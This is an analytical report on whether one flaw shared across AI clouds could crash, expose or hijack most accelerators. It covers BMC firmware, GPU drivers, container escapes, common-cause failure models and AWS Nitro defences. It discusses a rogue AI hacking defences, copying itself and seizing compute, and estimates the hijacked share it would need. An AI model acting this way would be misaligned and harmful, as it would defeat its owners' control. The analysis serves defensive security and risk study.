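# Shared hardware, firmware and software across AI clouds: could one flaw disable or compromise most accelerators at once?

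## What AI clouds share and what a single flaw would have to do

AI clouds are companies that rent out computing power for training and running AI models. The largest are the hyperscalers, general-purpose cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Smaller firms that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. These companies compete, and each has its own data centres, staff and networks, but they run many of the same parts: Nvidia chips and the software that controls them, remote-management firmware from a few suppliers, and the same handful of programs for distributing work. This is a monoculture, in which many separately owned systems rely on one component and so share its flaws. The question is whether one such flaw could disable or compromise most of the world's AI accelerators at once. An accelerator is a chip for AI computation, such as an Nvidia graphics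 processing unit (GPU), a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium.

The answer matters to a common argument for optimism about AI risk. In 2024, as TIME reported, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that governments and institutions with more computing power, or compute, would be able to check bad actors with less. He argued again in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, that defenders will have more compute and so will get more intelligence out of the same models. This premise fits ownership data from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the argument also depends on those chips working, and being under their owners' control, when the owners need them.

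Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes that assumption explicit in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a scenario in which a single superintelligent AI wipes out humanity. He thinks people with slightly weaker AI could defend themselves if three preconditions hold, one of which is that the leading AI cannot hack everyone else's defences and disable them immediately. He expects this one to hold in the long run because developers will use AI to find bugs in their code before they release it. He grants that in the short term, an attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many. If the defence failed, sanctions, legal liability and even physical force might lose their effect against an AI that can copy itself and secure its own compute or energy, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025).

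### One AI server, from the chip up

Nvidia's DGX H100 server is a useful example because Nvidia publishes its manuals and other manufacturers build servers around the same board of eight GPUs. The lowest layer is the accelerator with its memory. While a model runs, that memory holds its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who can read all of them has the model. Nvidia is the largest supplier of accelerators. Google and Amazon design their own, as do Meta and Microsoft on a smaller scale. Epoch AI adds up these different chips in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of one Nvidia H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because it leaves out memory and software.

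Each of these devices contains firmware, which is software that the device stores and runs itself, below the operating system. Firmware starts before the operating system, which is largely unable to monitor it. On the DGX H100, the GPUs, the switch chips that connect them and several smaller parts all have their own firmware, and according to NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*, a single operation updates everything on the GPU tray in parallel. Firmware is not always separate from ordinary software. Some Nvidia GPUs contain a small management processor, and NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware* explains that its firmware comes with the driver, so an operator who installs a new driver also replaces part of what runs inside the chip.

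The motherboard carries a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators power, monitor and reinstall the server remotely. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* notes that it works independently of the main operating system, even while the server is off. Control of the BMC gives nearly as much power over the server as physical access. Much of the industry buys the underlying firmware from one company, American Megatrends (AMI). SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Huawei and Nvidia among the makers whose devices contain it. When AMI fixes a flaw, each manufacturer has to pass the fix on to its own customers. Intruders who get into this firmware are also hard to remove. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, describes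 BMC implants that survive a reinstallation of the operating system and are still there when the next customer rents the machine.

Many AI servers have another computer inside the network card. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an account of tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran on 25 AI clouds, describes one such card, Nvidia's BlueField. It has its own processor cores, memory and Linux system, and wiping the server's disk does not wipe the card. Clouds use it to enforce the network boundaries between customers, and any cloud that follows Nvidia's reference design has these cards.

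The hypervisor is software that runs above the hardware and divides one physical server into separate virtual machines. Many clouds use KVM, which is part of Linux, while Microsoft has its own. The operating system of the physical machine is the host, and the one inside each virtual machine is a guest. A hypervisor can normally read and change the memory of all its guests, so the separation between customers on one server depends on it. However, Nanos and colleagues report that frontier AI labs rent "bare metal", meaning whole servers without a hypervisor, and generally give the cloud operator read access at most. On those machines, the lab runs most of the software stack and the cloud operator owns only the building and the hardware.

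Hosts and guests both usually run some version of Linux. The kernel, the core of an operating system, has full control of its machine, and so does any code inside it. That includes the driver, the software an operating system uses to control a device such as a GPU. Nvidia's *Kernel Modules* lists five kernel components that make up its Linux driver. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the same basic driver serves gaming PCs and cloud servers (*Nvidia transitioning to open-source GPU kernel modules for Linux*). This is a monoculture, since one flaw in the shared code could affect all of those machines. How much access an attacker gains from a driver flaw depends on where the driver runs. If a virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself, the driver runs in the guest, and an attacker who breaks it controls that guest but not yet the host. If customers share a server without virtual machines between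 them, the driver runs in the host's kernel, so an attacker who breaks it controls the host.

Such sharing relies on containers. A container is a packaged application that uses its host's kernel, which makes it lighter but less isolated than a virtual machine. Containers usually run on Docker, and an Nvidia add-on, the Container Toolkit, connects them to the GPU. Part of that add-on runs on the host with high privileges each time a container starts, and a flaw there can allow a container escape, in which an attacker breaks out to the machine hosting the container. Nanos and colleagues escaped this way at several providers and gained full control of the surrounding virtual machine. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine itself, which would have required a separate attack.

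Orchestration software, commonly the open-source Kubernetes or Slurm, assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster. Anyone who controls the orchestrator can start programs on every machine it manages, but that control doesn't extend beyond the cluster, which normally belongs to one operator. Model-serving software, such as the open-source vLLM, runs on top of these layers, where it loads the model's weights and answers users' requests. Its rights on the machine are modest, often those of an ordinary program in a container, but it is exposed to the public and handles both the weights and customers' text.

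Security agents span these layers. They are monitoring programs installed on each machine, from companies such as CrowdStrike or Microsoft, and often have deep privileges and frequent remote updates. A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 crashed computers around the world. According to Cyber Security News, these agents work at or above the operating system and miss firmware and the BMC. The article is not neutral, since it recommends a product that fills this gap, but the limitation follows from where the agents run.

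### Three outcomes and two causes

"Compromise" covers several outcomes with very different requirements. A crash is enough to cause an outage. Stealing models or data requires access to memory or storage and a way to move the contents out unnoticed. Hijacking, in which the machines keep running but work for someone else, requires lasting control over many of them while their owners try to regain it.

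Outages, hijackings and theft also affect the optimistic argument differently. Suppose the legitimate owners hold nearly all compute and a rogue AI almost none. An outage that removes a fraction *f* of the owners' chips leaves them with 1 − *f*, which is still far more than the rogue AI has unless *f* is close to one. In a hijacking, the attacker gains the chips the owners lose, so the owners' lead is gone once *f* reaches one half. Meta concedes that a self-improving AI might in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. If an attacker gets *k* times as much from each chip as the owners do, the two sides are level at *f* = 1/(1 + *k*), which for *k* = 100 is about 1% of the world's accelerators. This calculation assumes that only compute matters and that the owners never catch up in efficiency, so it is an extreme case. Still, it means that "most accelerators" is the right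 threshold for an outage but possibly far too high for a hijacking. Theft moves no chips, but it gives the thief a copy of a model that can run elsewhere, and no later patch can bring that copy back.

The cause could be an attack or a faulty update. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a few weeks' news, includes both a breach of the US Air Force's Cloud One and a halt to flights that the US aviation regulator ordered because of a router upgrade. A faulty update does not have to get past any defences, because it arrives through a channel that the owners opened themselves. It typically causes an outage and might accidentally weaken a barrier between customers, but it cannot put the machines to work for anyone. The two causes can combine when an attacker corrupts a supplier's software and lets the normal update process deliver it. The same summary includes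 one such case, an attack through LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to AI models.

Either cause can produce a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail for one shared reason. If each of *n* clouds had an unrelated defect that disabled it with probability *p* in a given week, all of them would go down in the same week with probability *p* to the power *n*, which is tiny for even a few clouds. If the defect is in a part they all share, the probability can be nearly as high as *p*. Backup capacity at a second cloud therefore protects a customer against unrelated defects but may do little against a shared one.

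### What a fleet-wide compromise requires

A flaw in a common part would have to meet many conditions to disable or compromise most accelerators. The part must be present on most of them, in a version that contains the flaw. The attacker also needs a way to reach it in many clouds. Some flaws are open to anyone who can send a message over the internet, and others only to a paying customer with a program already on the machine. In a well-run data centre, a BMC flaw is open only to someone inside the operator's management network.

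The flaw must also give the attacker enough privilege for their purpose, and often one flaw is not enough. NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed on 6 December 2026 that an intruder had used a flaw in an Nvidia GPU driver to reach a container, and KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* adds that malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors. Getting from the container to the hypervisors may have required another flaw. The same method must also work on different chip generations, software versions and configurations, and a failed attempt can crash a server and alert its owner. The attacker must act within the patch window, the time between when they can first use the flaw and when the affected machines are repaired. A hijacker must keep control even after that, against owners who can cut the network cable or the power.

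Three of these conditions lend themselves to counting:

**affected share = S × R × U**

S is the share of the world's accelerators, measured in H100-equivalents, that carry the flawed component. R is the share of those accelerators that the attacker can reach. U is the share of the reachable ones that are still unpatched when the attack happens.

R is the reachable fraction of the accelerators that carry the component, and U is the unpatched fraction of those that both carry it and are reachable. The product is therefore P(carries) × P(reachable | carries) × P(unpatched | carries and reachable). Industry-wide averages for R and U would give the wrong answer if the factors are correlated, and there is reason to think they are. On one shared cluster, Nanos and colleagues found software more than two years out of date, and the same provider had left a management service on every machine open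 to the public internet. If operators who leave machines exposed also tend to neglect patching, U is higher among reachable machines than it is overall.

U also has to count repairs that have taken effect, not just those that have been downloaded. On the DGX H100, NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* prescribes a reset for a new BMC version and a full power cycle for the GPU tray. For a few components, a person or a remote-controlled power unit has to disconnect the power. Until the required step is done, the old firmware keeps running. If the update itself is faulty, R becomes the share of machines that accept it, and U the share that install it before the supplier withdraws it. The operators who patch fastest, and who are safest from attackers, are therefore the first to go down.

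The product gives the number of accelerators affected but not how badly they are affected. Public vulnerability records cover severity but not reach. A flaw receives an identifier, its CVE number, and usually a CVSS score from 0 to 10, which rates how severe the flaw is on a system that has it, regardless of how many systems do. In October 2026, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reported a flaw that left hundreds of GPU servers exposed to anyone on the internet. An attacker could use it to crash the tool that reports on the GPUs' condition, which is a nuisance for the operator but neither steals a model nor takes over a machine. A flaw in KVM followed a month later. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), researchers inside one virtual machine at the cloud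 company DigitalOcean used it to read 127 gigabytes of the host's memory, where other customers' data may lie. This flaw works only on servers with AMD processors that allow virtual machines inside virtual machines, which limits its S, but it is far more dangerous than the monitoring flaw on any server it reaches.

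## The case that a shared stack could fail all at once

Security researchers were warning about monocultures long before AI clouds existed. The best-known warning is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which argued that society was in danger because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows, so one attack could work almost everywhere. The report focused on Microsoft but argued that the same would apply to any company with similar dominance. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade group that had already spoken against Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, though it said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer's employer, a supplier to Microsoft, fired him over the report.

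### From crops to computers

The argument is an analogy with farming. A farmer who plants a single variety can lose the whole harvest to one disease, however much is planted. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2018), in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, give two examples. The nineteenth-century Irish famine was worse because so much of the potato crop was one variety, the Irish Lumper. A fungus nearly wiped out the Gros Michel banana, which growers replaced around 1950 with the Cavendish. Cavendish plants are clones, and a closely related fungus now threatens them too.

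Geer and colleagues thought an attack could threaten a whole society in two ways. It could hit a unique and indispensable machine, such as an airport's flight control computer, or it could spread from machine to machine without anyone being able to stop it. Specialists can guard the unique machines because there are few of them. Spreading attacks are harder to stop, and they depend on machines being alike. The Nimda and Slammer worms, programs that copied themselves across networks, moved quickly between Windows computers because the next computer usually ran much the same software as the last.

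Stamp (2004), in *Risks of Monoculture*, describes another case, the Blaster worm of August 2003, which infected more than 1.4 million Windows systems in less than a month. It exploited a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program write data beyond the memory set aside for it. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so an attack that works on one copy works on all of them. Stamp suggests that the case for diversity may be even stronger in computing than in biology, because a disease finds its victims at random, while a human attacker can pick the most common system to get more spectacular results.

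The economics also favour the attacker. Suppose an attack costs *C* to develop and *m* to use on each machine. Attacking *N* identical machines then costs *C* + *mN*, so the cost per machine falls towards *m* as *N* grows. If the machines ran *v* different systems that each needed a separate attack, the total would be roughly *vC* + *mN*. Geer and colleagues add that other people pay for the computers the attacker uses. They estimated that the computing power available for misuse was doubling every ten months because owners kept buying more and faster machines. Likewise, each new AI data centre that uses the same driver makes a flaw in that driver more valuable to an attacker, while the cost of finding the flaw stays the same.

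Simulations give the argument some support. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*, Chen, Cam and Xu (2021) modelled an attacker moving through a network whose computers ran different versions of the same programs. More versions slowed the attacker and raised the number of exploits needed. Reshuffling the versions on a schedule helped only if the defender did it widely and often, which was expensive. Reshuffling in response to detected attacks usually worked much better. Chen and colleagues caution that these results depend on the settings they chose.

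Geer and colleagues also doubted that patches gave enough protection. Microsoft had issued 39 in 2003 by mid-September, about one every six days. Many home users didn't know how to keep up, and operators of critical systems hesitated to install patches because a patch could break something. The patch for the flaw Slammer used was six months old when the worm struck. Attackers could also combine flaws, as in the Nimda worm, which spread in five different ways.

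Their main remedy was to cap any one operating system at 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer Office on other systems, so that customers could leave Windows without losing their documents. They saw little use in splitting Microsoft into separate operating system and applications companies, because that would create two monopolies. For AI compute, a 50% cap would protect much better against outages than against hijacking, since hijacking half of the chips is enough to end the owners' lead.

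Stamp was interested in a more technical remedy, giving each customer a copy of the program that behaves identically but has different code inside. An attacker would then probably need several attacks to exploit the same mistake. This can't remove flaws in the protocols that computers must share to communicate, and it makes software harder to develop and maintain. He also saw that monocultures persist because each buyer is better off with the popular product, for which support is easy to find, even though everyone would be safer with more variety. Geer and colleagues wanted users to be able to sue over security flaws, but Stamp worried that more liability would favour the richest companies and so reduce diversity further.

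In his opening speech at a 2004 debate, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, Geer said the danger was avoidable, but that avoiding it would be neither cheap nor easy. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, one of his co-authors, listed flaws in the analysis.

### Why a second cloud may not help

Spare parts in a machine, like backup clouds, do little against a fault they all share. The nuclear industry has studied such common-cause failures since the 1970s, and the most widely used tool is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain it as follows. A component's failure rate λ has two parts, one for failures that affect only that component and one for failures with a shared cause:

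**λ = λ(independent) + λ(common), with β = λ(common) / λ**

Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that also take down its spares. A common-cause failure needs a root cause, such as a programming mistake, and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause. Rausand and Lundteigen list shared hardware, software, procedures and maintenance staff among the coupling factors. Two clouds with different owners, buildings and employees avoid several of these factors, but if both run the same GPU driver, that software still couples them.

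Suppose three clouds each have a 5% chance per year of suffering a disabling flaw. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all three suffer one in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. Now suppose a fifth of each cloud's risk comes from a part they all share (β = 20%). Each cloud then has a 4% risk of its own, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the shared part disables all three. The chance that all three fail in the same year rises to about 0.01 + (0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04), or 1.006%. That is about 80 times higher, even though each cloud's total risk is still about 5%.

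Adding more clouds with the same shared part makes the independent term even smaller but leaves the 1% unchanged. The example probably understates the difference. Three unrelated failures in one year would mostly fall in different weeks, so the customer could switch to a cloud that still worked. A shared flaw is more likely to affect all three at once.

The 20% is invented, like the rest of the example, and the result depends heavily on it. For industrial safety equipment, the standard IEC 61508 gives values of β between 0.5% and 5% for controllers and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, goes up to 30%. The table applies such values to the same three clouds.

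| β, the shared part of each cloud's risk | Chance that all three clouds fail in a year | Compared with independent clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125% | the same |
| 0.5% | 0.037% | 3 times |
| 5% | 0.26% | 21 times |
| 10% | 0.51% | 41 times |
| 20% | 1.0% | 80 times |
| 30% | 1.5% | 120 times |

Even the smallest of these values triples the risk, but it's hard to know which value fits AI clouds. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) says that most models of common-cause failure take their parameters from operating data. AI clouds are too new to have a long record. Industrial figures may also be too low, because they mostly describe accidents, whereas an attacker who wants to hit several clouds will look for the parts they share. β may also be above zero when clouds use different software. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman recount that researchers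 once had teams write the same program independently, hoping that the versions would also fail independently, but later experiments showed that they did not.

In another respect the beta-factor model is too pessimistic, since it assumes that a common cause always takes down every component. A flaw in a shared driver might not affect a cloud that runs an older version or blocks the attacker's way in. Rausand and Lundteigen also describe the binomial failure rate model, which treats a common cause as a shock that each component may or may not survive. In the invented example, suppose the shared flaw still has a 1% chance of appearing each year but disables each cloud only half the time, while each cloud's total risk remains 5%. The chance that all three fail is then about 0.15%, much less than 1% but still around twelve times the figure for independent clouds.

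### From Windows to AI clouds

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made a version of this argument about finance in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026). Banks, payment systems and markets use much of the same software and many of the same cloud services. The IMF argued that AI can greatly reduce the time and money an attacker needs to find and exploit a flaw, which makes simultaneous attacks on widely used systems more likely and correlated failures a growing part of cyber risk. It expected two protections to erode quickly. The most capable AI models were not yet widely available, and specialised financial software was harder to attack than open-source code because outsiders could not read it. The second protection is already weak for AI clouds because much of what they share, including Linux, Kubernetes and vLLM, is open source.

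Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) develop the warning in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF paper that presents their own views, not necessarily the IMF's. Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from public release in April 2026. In internal tests, it found thousands of serious and previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. AI is thus lowering *C*, which helps an attacker in a monoculture but also weakens diversity as a defence, because diversity works by making the attacker incur *C* several times. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that the same tools help defenders find flaws first, but doubt that this will fully offset the danger.

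They also distinguish two risks. Many institutions may depend on one provider, such as a large cloud company, and stop working when it fails. Or the institutions may use different providers that rely on the same technology, so that one flaw affects them all. An AI company that rents from both Microsoft and CoreWeave reduces the first risk, but not the risk of a flaw in an Nvidia driver that both providers use.

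Writers on AI risk mostly apply the argument to AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes widely used models as single points of failure, because a fault in one can spread to every application built on it. Even models from different developers may share weaknesses if they process information in similar ways. For insurers, a shared failure would bring claims from many customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. It describes losses from the failure of one of these suppliers as uninsurable for now, and advises insurers to exclude such losses from their policies.

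Few authors claim that one flaw could disable or compromise most accelerators at once. Eclypsium comes close. It found Nvidia's Container Toolkit beneath managed AI services at every major cloud provider, and concluded that a 2025 flaw in the toolkit put shared GPU infrastructure at risk across the industry. However, Eclypsium sells protection against such flaws, and a tool can be in use at every provider without running on most of their chips. The case is largely extended from arguments about other things. The IMF's warning is about banks, and the argument about models concerns a different layer of the stack.

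The closest precedent involves supercomputers. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman measured the diversity of operating systems with a formula from ecology:

**D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)**

Here pᵢ is the share of each system, and *D* is the number of equally common systems that would be just as diverse. Four systems with a quarter of the market each give *D* = 4. Desktop computers in June 2013, with Windows at about 92%, scored 1.39. The world's 500 fastest supercomputers scored even lower, at 1.27. Their dominant system was free and open source, so a monopolist's business practices cannot explain the lack of variety. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman mention a criminal who boasted of having access to almost half of these 500 machines. They find this believable because the machines were so alike, but the boast is weak evidence, and they do not show that any access came through a shared flaw.

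### What the argument has to establish

For one flaw to affect most accelerators, it must be widely present (*S*), attackers must be able to reach it (*R*), and the damage must come before owners can patch (*U*). If each condition held for an equal share of accelerators, that share would have to be above 79% for the product of the three to exceed one half. In the extreme hijacking case, where about 1% of the world's accelerators is enough, each share would need to be only 22%.

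Presence is the easiest of the three to argue for. But the number of companies that use a product is a poor measure of it, because a flaw might exist only in some releases or on some chips.

The comparison with Windows is weakest on how far an attack could spread. Geer and colleagues thought the danger was greatest among ordinary users, and that trained specialists mostly protected the core of the network. AI data centres look more like that core. The Windows worms could also travel from one infected computer to the next, which made them cascades as well as common-cause failures. Clouds with separate networks may offer no such path, in which case an attacker would have to break into each cloud separately or corrupt an update that all of them install.

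The attacker's aim determines how close together the failures must be. If a flaw disables one cloud on Monday and another on Thursday, and each recovers within a day, a customer who uses both never loses all service. A hijacker has to keep control of the first machines while taking over the rest, and by then every owner is on alert. A thief can work through the clouds one at a time, because they keep whatever they have already copied.

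## The case that uniform systems can be defended and contained

People who defend uniform systems accept that identical machines share their flaws, but argue that one system is easier to secure than many and that variety can give attackers more ways in. For AI clouds, they can also point out that the largest providers buy the same chips but design much of the surrounding server themselves, which could keep an intruder from getting far.

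### One system for the experts to secure

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argued that the usual view of monocultures as exceptionally vulnerable is too simple and misleading. Birman and Schneider had studied the question for the US Air Force, which wanted virtually the same operating system and applications on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) explains their reasoning more fully and draws on a 2007 workshop with 18 speakers from industry and academia.

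The analysis depends on what kind of mistake an attacker exploits. A configuration attack exploits a mistake by the person who set up the machine. A technology attack exploits a programming or design error in the software. A trust attack exploits one machine's excessive access to another, which the network's designers allowed because they assumed it was safe.

Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture, mainly as a defence against configuration attacks. Settings are hard to get right, so it is better for a few experts to choose them once. If administrators set up 1,000 machines separately, with a 1% chance of a serious mistake on each, the chance of making none would be about 0.004%. AI cloud operators still make configuration mistakes, such as the exposed management service that Nanos and colleagues found. However, the workshop had no data on how common configuration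 attacks were, and the advice is much weaker if they are rare. A shared configuration also copies any mistake the experts make to every machine.

Schneier makes a similar point about expertise in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He thinks one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two looked after by less expert administrators. Running a second system would also lose an organisation economies of scale, though it would not double costs.

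A widely used system may also get more scrutiny. In 2017, Google reported that its team had found and fixed nine vulnerabilities in KVM, the hypervisor inside Linux. If such fixes go into the common code, every other cloud that uses KVM benefits. But over the same period, the open-source community found no KVM flaws that affected Google's cloud. So the scrutiny came from one company with a strong reason to look, and wide use alone may not have been enough to attract it.

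Identical programs can help protect each other. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that independent copies of an application share the work of watching for flaws and attacks, and that any copy that detects one notify the rest. The warning is useful because the other copies have the same flaw, but it comes too late if the attacker hits all of them at once.

These advantages reduce the risk to each machine, but the risk that most machines fail together can still rise. In the earlier example, three clouds each have an independent 5% chance per year of suffering a disabling flaw. If they adopt a common system that halves each cloud's risk to 2.5%, and a fifth of the remaining risk comes from the part they share, the chance that all three fail in the same year rises from 0.0125% to about 0.5%, a 40-fold increase. To bring that chance back to 0.0125%, the common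 system would have to cut each cloud's original risk about 80-fold.

Faster repairs have a limit too, because nobody can repair a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Suppose an attacker can use a flaw for 300 days before the defenders discover it. If a uniform fleet then takes three days to repair instead of 30, the patch window shrinks from 330 days to 303. If the attacker uses the flaw everywhere at once before anyone else has found it, no machines are patched, and *U* is 1 however quickly the owners can install a fix. Scrutiny helps more than speed in this case, since it may uncover the flaw before the attack. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, compared monocultures to farmland that needs ever more energy and fertiliser. A uniform system also needs constant work, because its defenders have to keep finding flaws before attackers do.

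### How identical programs can differ to an attacker

Birman and Schneider wanted the Air Force to combine uniformity with automated diversity, in which a tool makes small random changes to each copy of a program, much as Stamp had proposed. They expected that attackers who ran out of configuration mistakes to exploit would turn to flaws in the shared software, where a monoculture is weakest. The best-known form of automated diversity is address space randomisation. Windows Vista already used it for the operating system, though not for most applications. Windows XP lacked it, which was a reason for the Air Force to move off XP quickly.

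A program's code and data are stored at numbered addresses in memory. An attacker who exploits a buffer overflow often needs to send the program to a particular address that holds code useful for the attack. If every copy of the program has the same layout, the attacker can find the address on one machine and use it on all the others. With randomisation, the operating system chooses a new layout when it loads the program and adjusts the program's own references to match. The program still works as usual, but an attack that relies on the old address reaches the wrong place and normally crashes the program. Other tools change how a program encodes its instructions or stores its values. According to Schneider, an attack on a program with automated diversity typically stops after two to four instructions.

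This protection is probabilistic. Suppose there are 65,536 equally likely layouts and an attacker makes one attempt on each of a million identical machines. The attacker would take over about 15 and crash nearly all the others. More attempts would improve the attacker's odds, but the owners would find it hard to miss so many crashes.

With randomisation, an attempted mass hijacking therefore mostly causes an outage instead. The Air Force could not easily accept this, because it needs its computers to work in combat. The result is much more acceptable when the concern is who controls the most compute, because the owners' lead can survive a far larger outage than hijacking. Randomisation does not stop an attacker who only wants to take the clouds down.

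It also depends on keeping the layout secret. *N-Variant Systems*, which proposes running several variants together so that no secret is needed, notes that attackers have defeated memory randomisation remotely. The secret can leak through an insider, easily guessed random numbers, or a side channel, meaning an indirect clue such as how long an operation takes. Even the memory record a program leaves after a failed attack may contain it. Attackers who rent space in an AI cloud have an advantage because they can run their own programs on the machine and look for such indirect clues.

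Many flaws don't involve memory addresses, including those in shared protocols that Stamp mentioned. A container tool that carries out a dangerous instruction will do so wherever its code sits in memory. Randomisation also doesn't protect against a stolen administrator password or a faulty update that makes every copy do the wrong thing.

### When variety helps the attacker

Birman and Schneider think variety can be dangerous mainly because of trust attacks. Machines inside one network usually trust each other more than they trust outsiders. If they all run different software, an attacker has more flaws to choose from, and compromising one machine may give access to the rest. Schneier likewise thinks a network is mostly as secure as its weakest component. He also doubts that adding a second operating system protects much, because biological diversity involves hundreds of crop varieties or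 millions of genomes, far more than two.

Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, tested whether varied software makes a network more secure, using a simulated company network of 2,003 computers. The network had three servers and ten groups of 200 ordinary machines, each with four applications, a set of shared libraries and an operating system. The model tracked which pieces of software could call each other and which machines could communicate. The attacker first broke into vulnerable programs from outside, then tried to take over the operating systems beneath them and move on to other machines.

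Chen and colleagues varied how many independent versions each program had, which layers had more than one version, how likely each version was to contain a flaw, and what share of the flaws the attacker could exploit. They measured the percentage of applications and operating systems the attacker controlled, averaged over 100 runs.

Ten versions gave almost the same result as one when all of them were equally likely to be flawed. Ten versions contain about ten times as many flaws in total, and the attacker could exploit a fixed share of these, so the same proportion of the network was compromised. Variety increased the damage when the alternatives were more likely to be flawed. Ten versions with a 20% chance of a flaw in each led to 1.5 times the damage of a single version with a 10% chance. This could easily happen in practice, since a company that pays for several versions may have less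 to spend on the quality of each. In another test, switching half the computers to an operating system that was twice as likely to be vulnerable raised the share of applications under the attacker's control from 37% to 45%.

These results depend on the assumption that an attacker's supply of exploits grows with the number of flaws. Geer and colleagues assume the opposite, that each additional exploit is hard to obtain. When Chen and colleagues limited the attacker to two exploits per program, variety did help, but only with more than ten versions, and each added version helped less. Few shared parts of an AI cloud have close to ten alternatives. AI that finds flaws easily would also bring real attackers closer to the case in which variety makes no difference.

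However, averages don't show what worried Geer most. In the simulation, damage to the uniform network rose in sudden jumps as the attacker gained exploits, while damage to the varied network rose gradually. The table uses a simpler calculation to show why this matters. It assumes that each version has a 20% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use, all versions are equally common, and an attack on one version cannot spread to another.

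| | One version | Ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of machines the attacker takes over | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of taking over at least a tenth | 20% | 89% |
| Chance of taking over more than half | 20% | 0.6% |
| Chance of taking over all of them | 20% | 0.00001% |

Variety is thus an excellent defence against an attacker who needs most of the world's accelerators, provided the flaws are independent, but a poor one against a thief who needs only one vulnerable cloud with a copy of the model. If 1% of accelerators is enough for a hijacker, having ten versions rather than one makes a successful hijacking more likely, as long as the attacker has the resources to search all ten for flaws. Geer and colleagues' remedy of capping each system's market share would then increase that risk.

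The objection about trust is much stronger inside one cloud than between clouds. Amazon has little reason to let its servers trust Google's, so an intruder in one company's network doesn't automatically get a path into the other's. *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that cuts risky links, such as those between neighbouring machines with the same software, and adds safer ones. In simulations on three real network layouts, it worked better than reassigning software among the machines. Both points favour uniform, well-run systems within each cloud and firm separation between clouds.

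Chen and colleagues' simulation has clear limits: it used an invented network, left out insiders and assumed that attackers could not break the firewalls. The most effective defences in the simulation were reducing the number of flaws an attacker could use and letting each application call only the functions it needed.

### What the largest clouds build around the chips

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, applies a similar principle of restricted access in hardware through a design called Nitro. AWS (2024) states that all the server types it has launched since the start of 2018 use Nitro. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, customers' programs run on the server's main board, while networking, storage and management run on separate computers in the same enclosure, called Nitro Cards. Amazon's own engineers develop the cards' processors and firmware. The main board can reach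 the outside world only through these cards.

In AWS's Nitro System, a security chip on the main board holds the processors and any baseboard management controller (BMC) in reset until the main Nitro Card has checked their firmware. The chip also prevents the processors from rewriting firmware, which matters most when customers rent a whole server and no hypervisor separates them from the hardware. The BMC connects to the Nitro Cards over a private link, and the security chip can block its connection to the main processors. An attacker in a rented server would therefore have trouble reaching the BMC, even if its firmware contained a flaw common to many manufacturers' BMCs.

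Nitro's hypervisor does little more than divide up memory, processors and devices. It has no networking software, device drivers or command line, so an intruder who broke into it would have few tools for reaching other servers. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro's components never start outgoing connections during normal operation. If code in the hypervisor tries to contact the cards, the cards reject the attempt and raise an alarm. AWS also told customers that its employees cannot access customers' workloads, and AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as extending this promise to servers with Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

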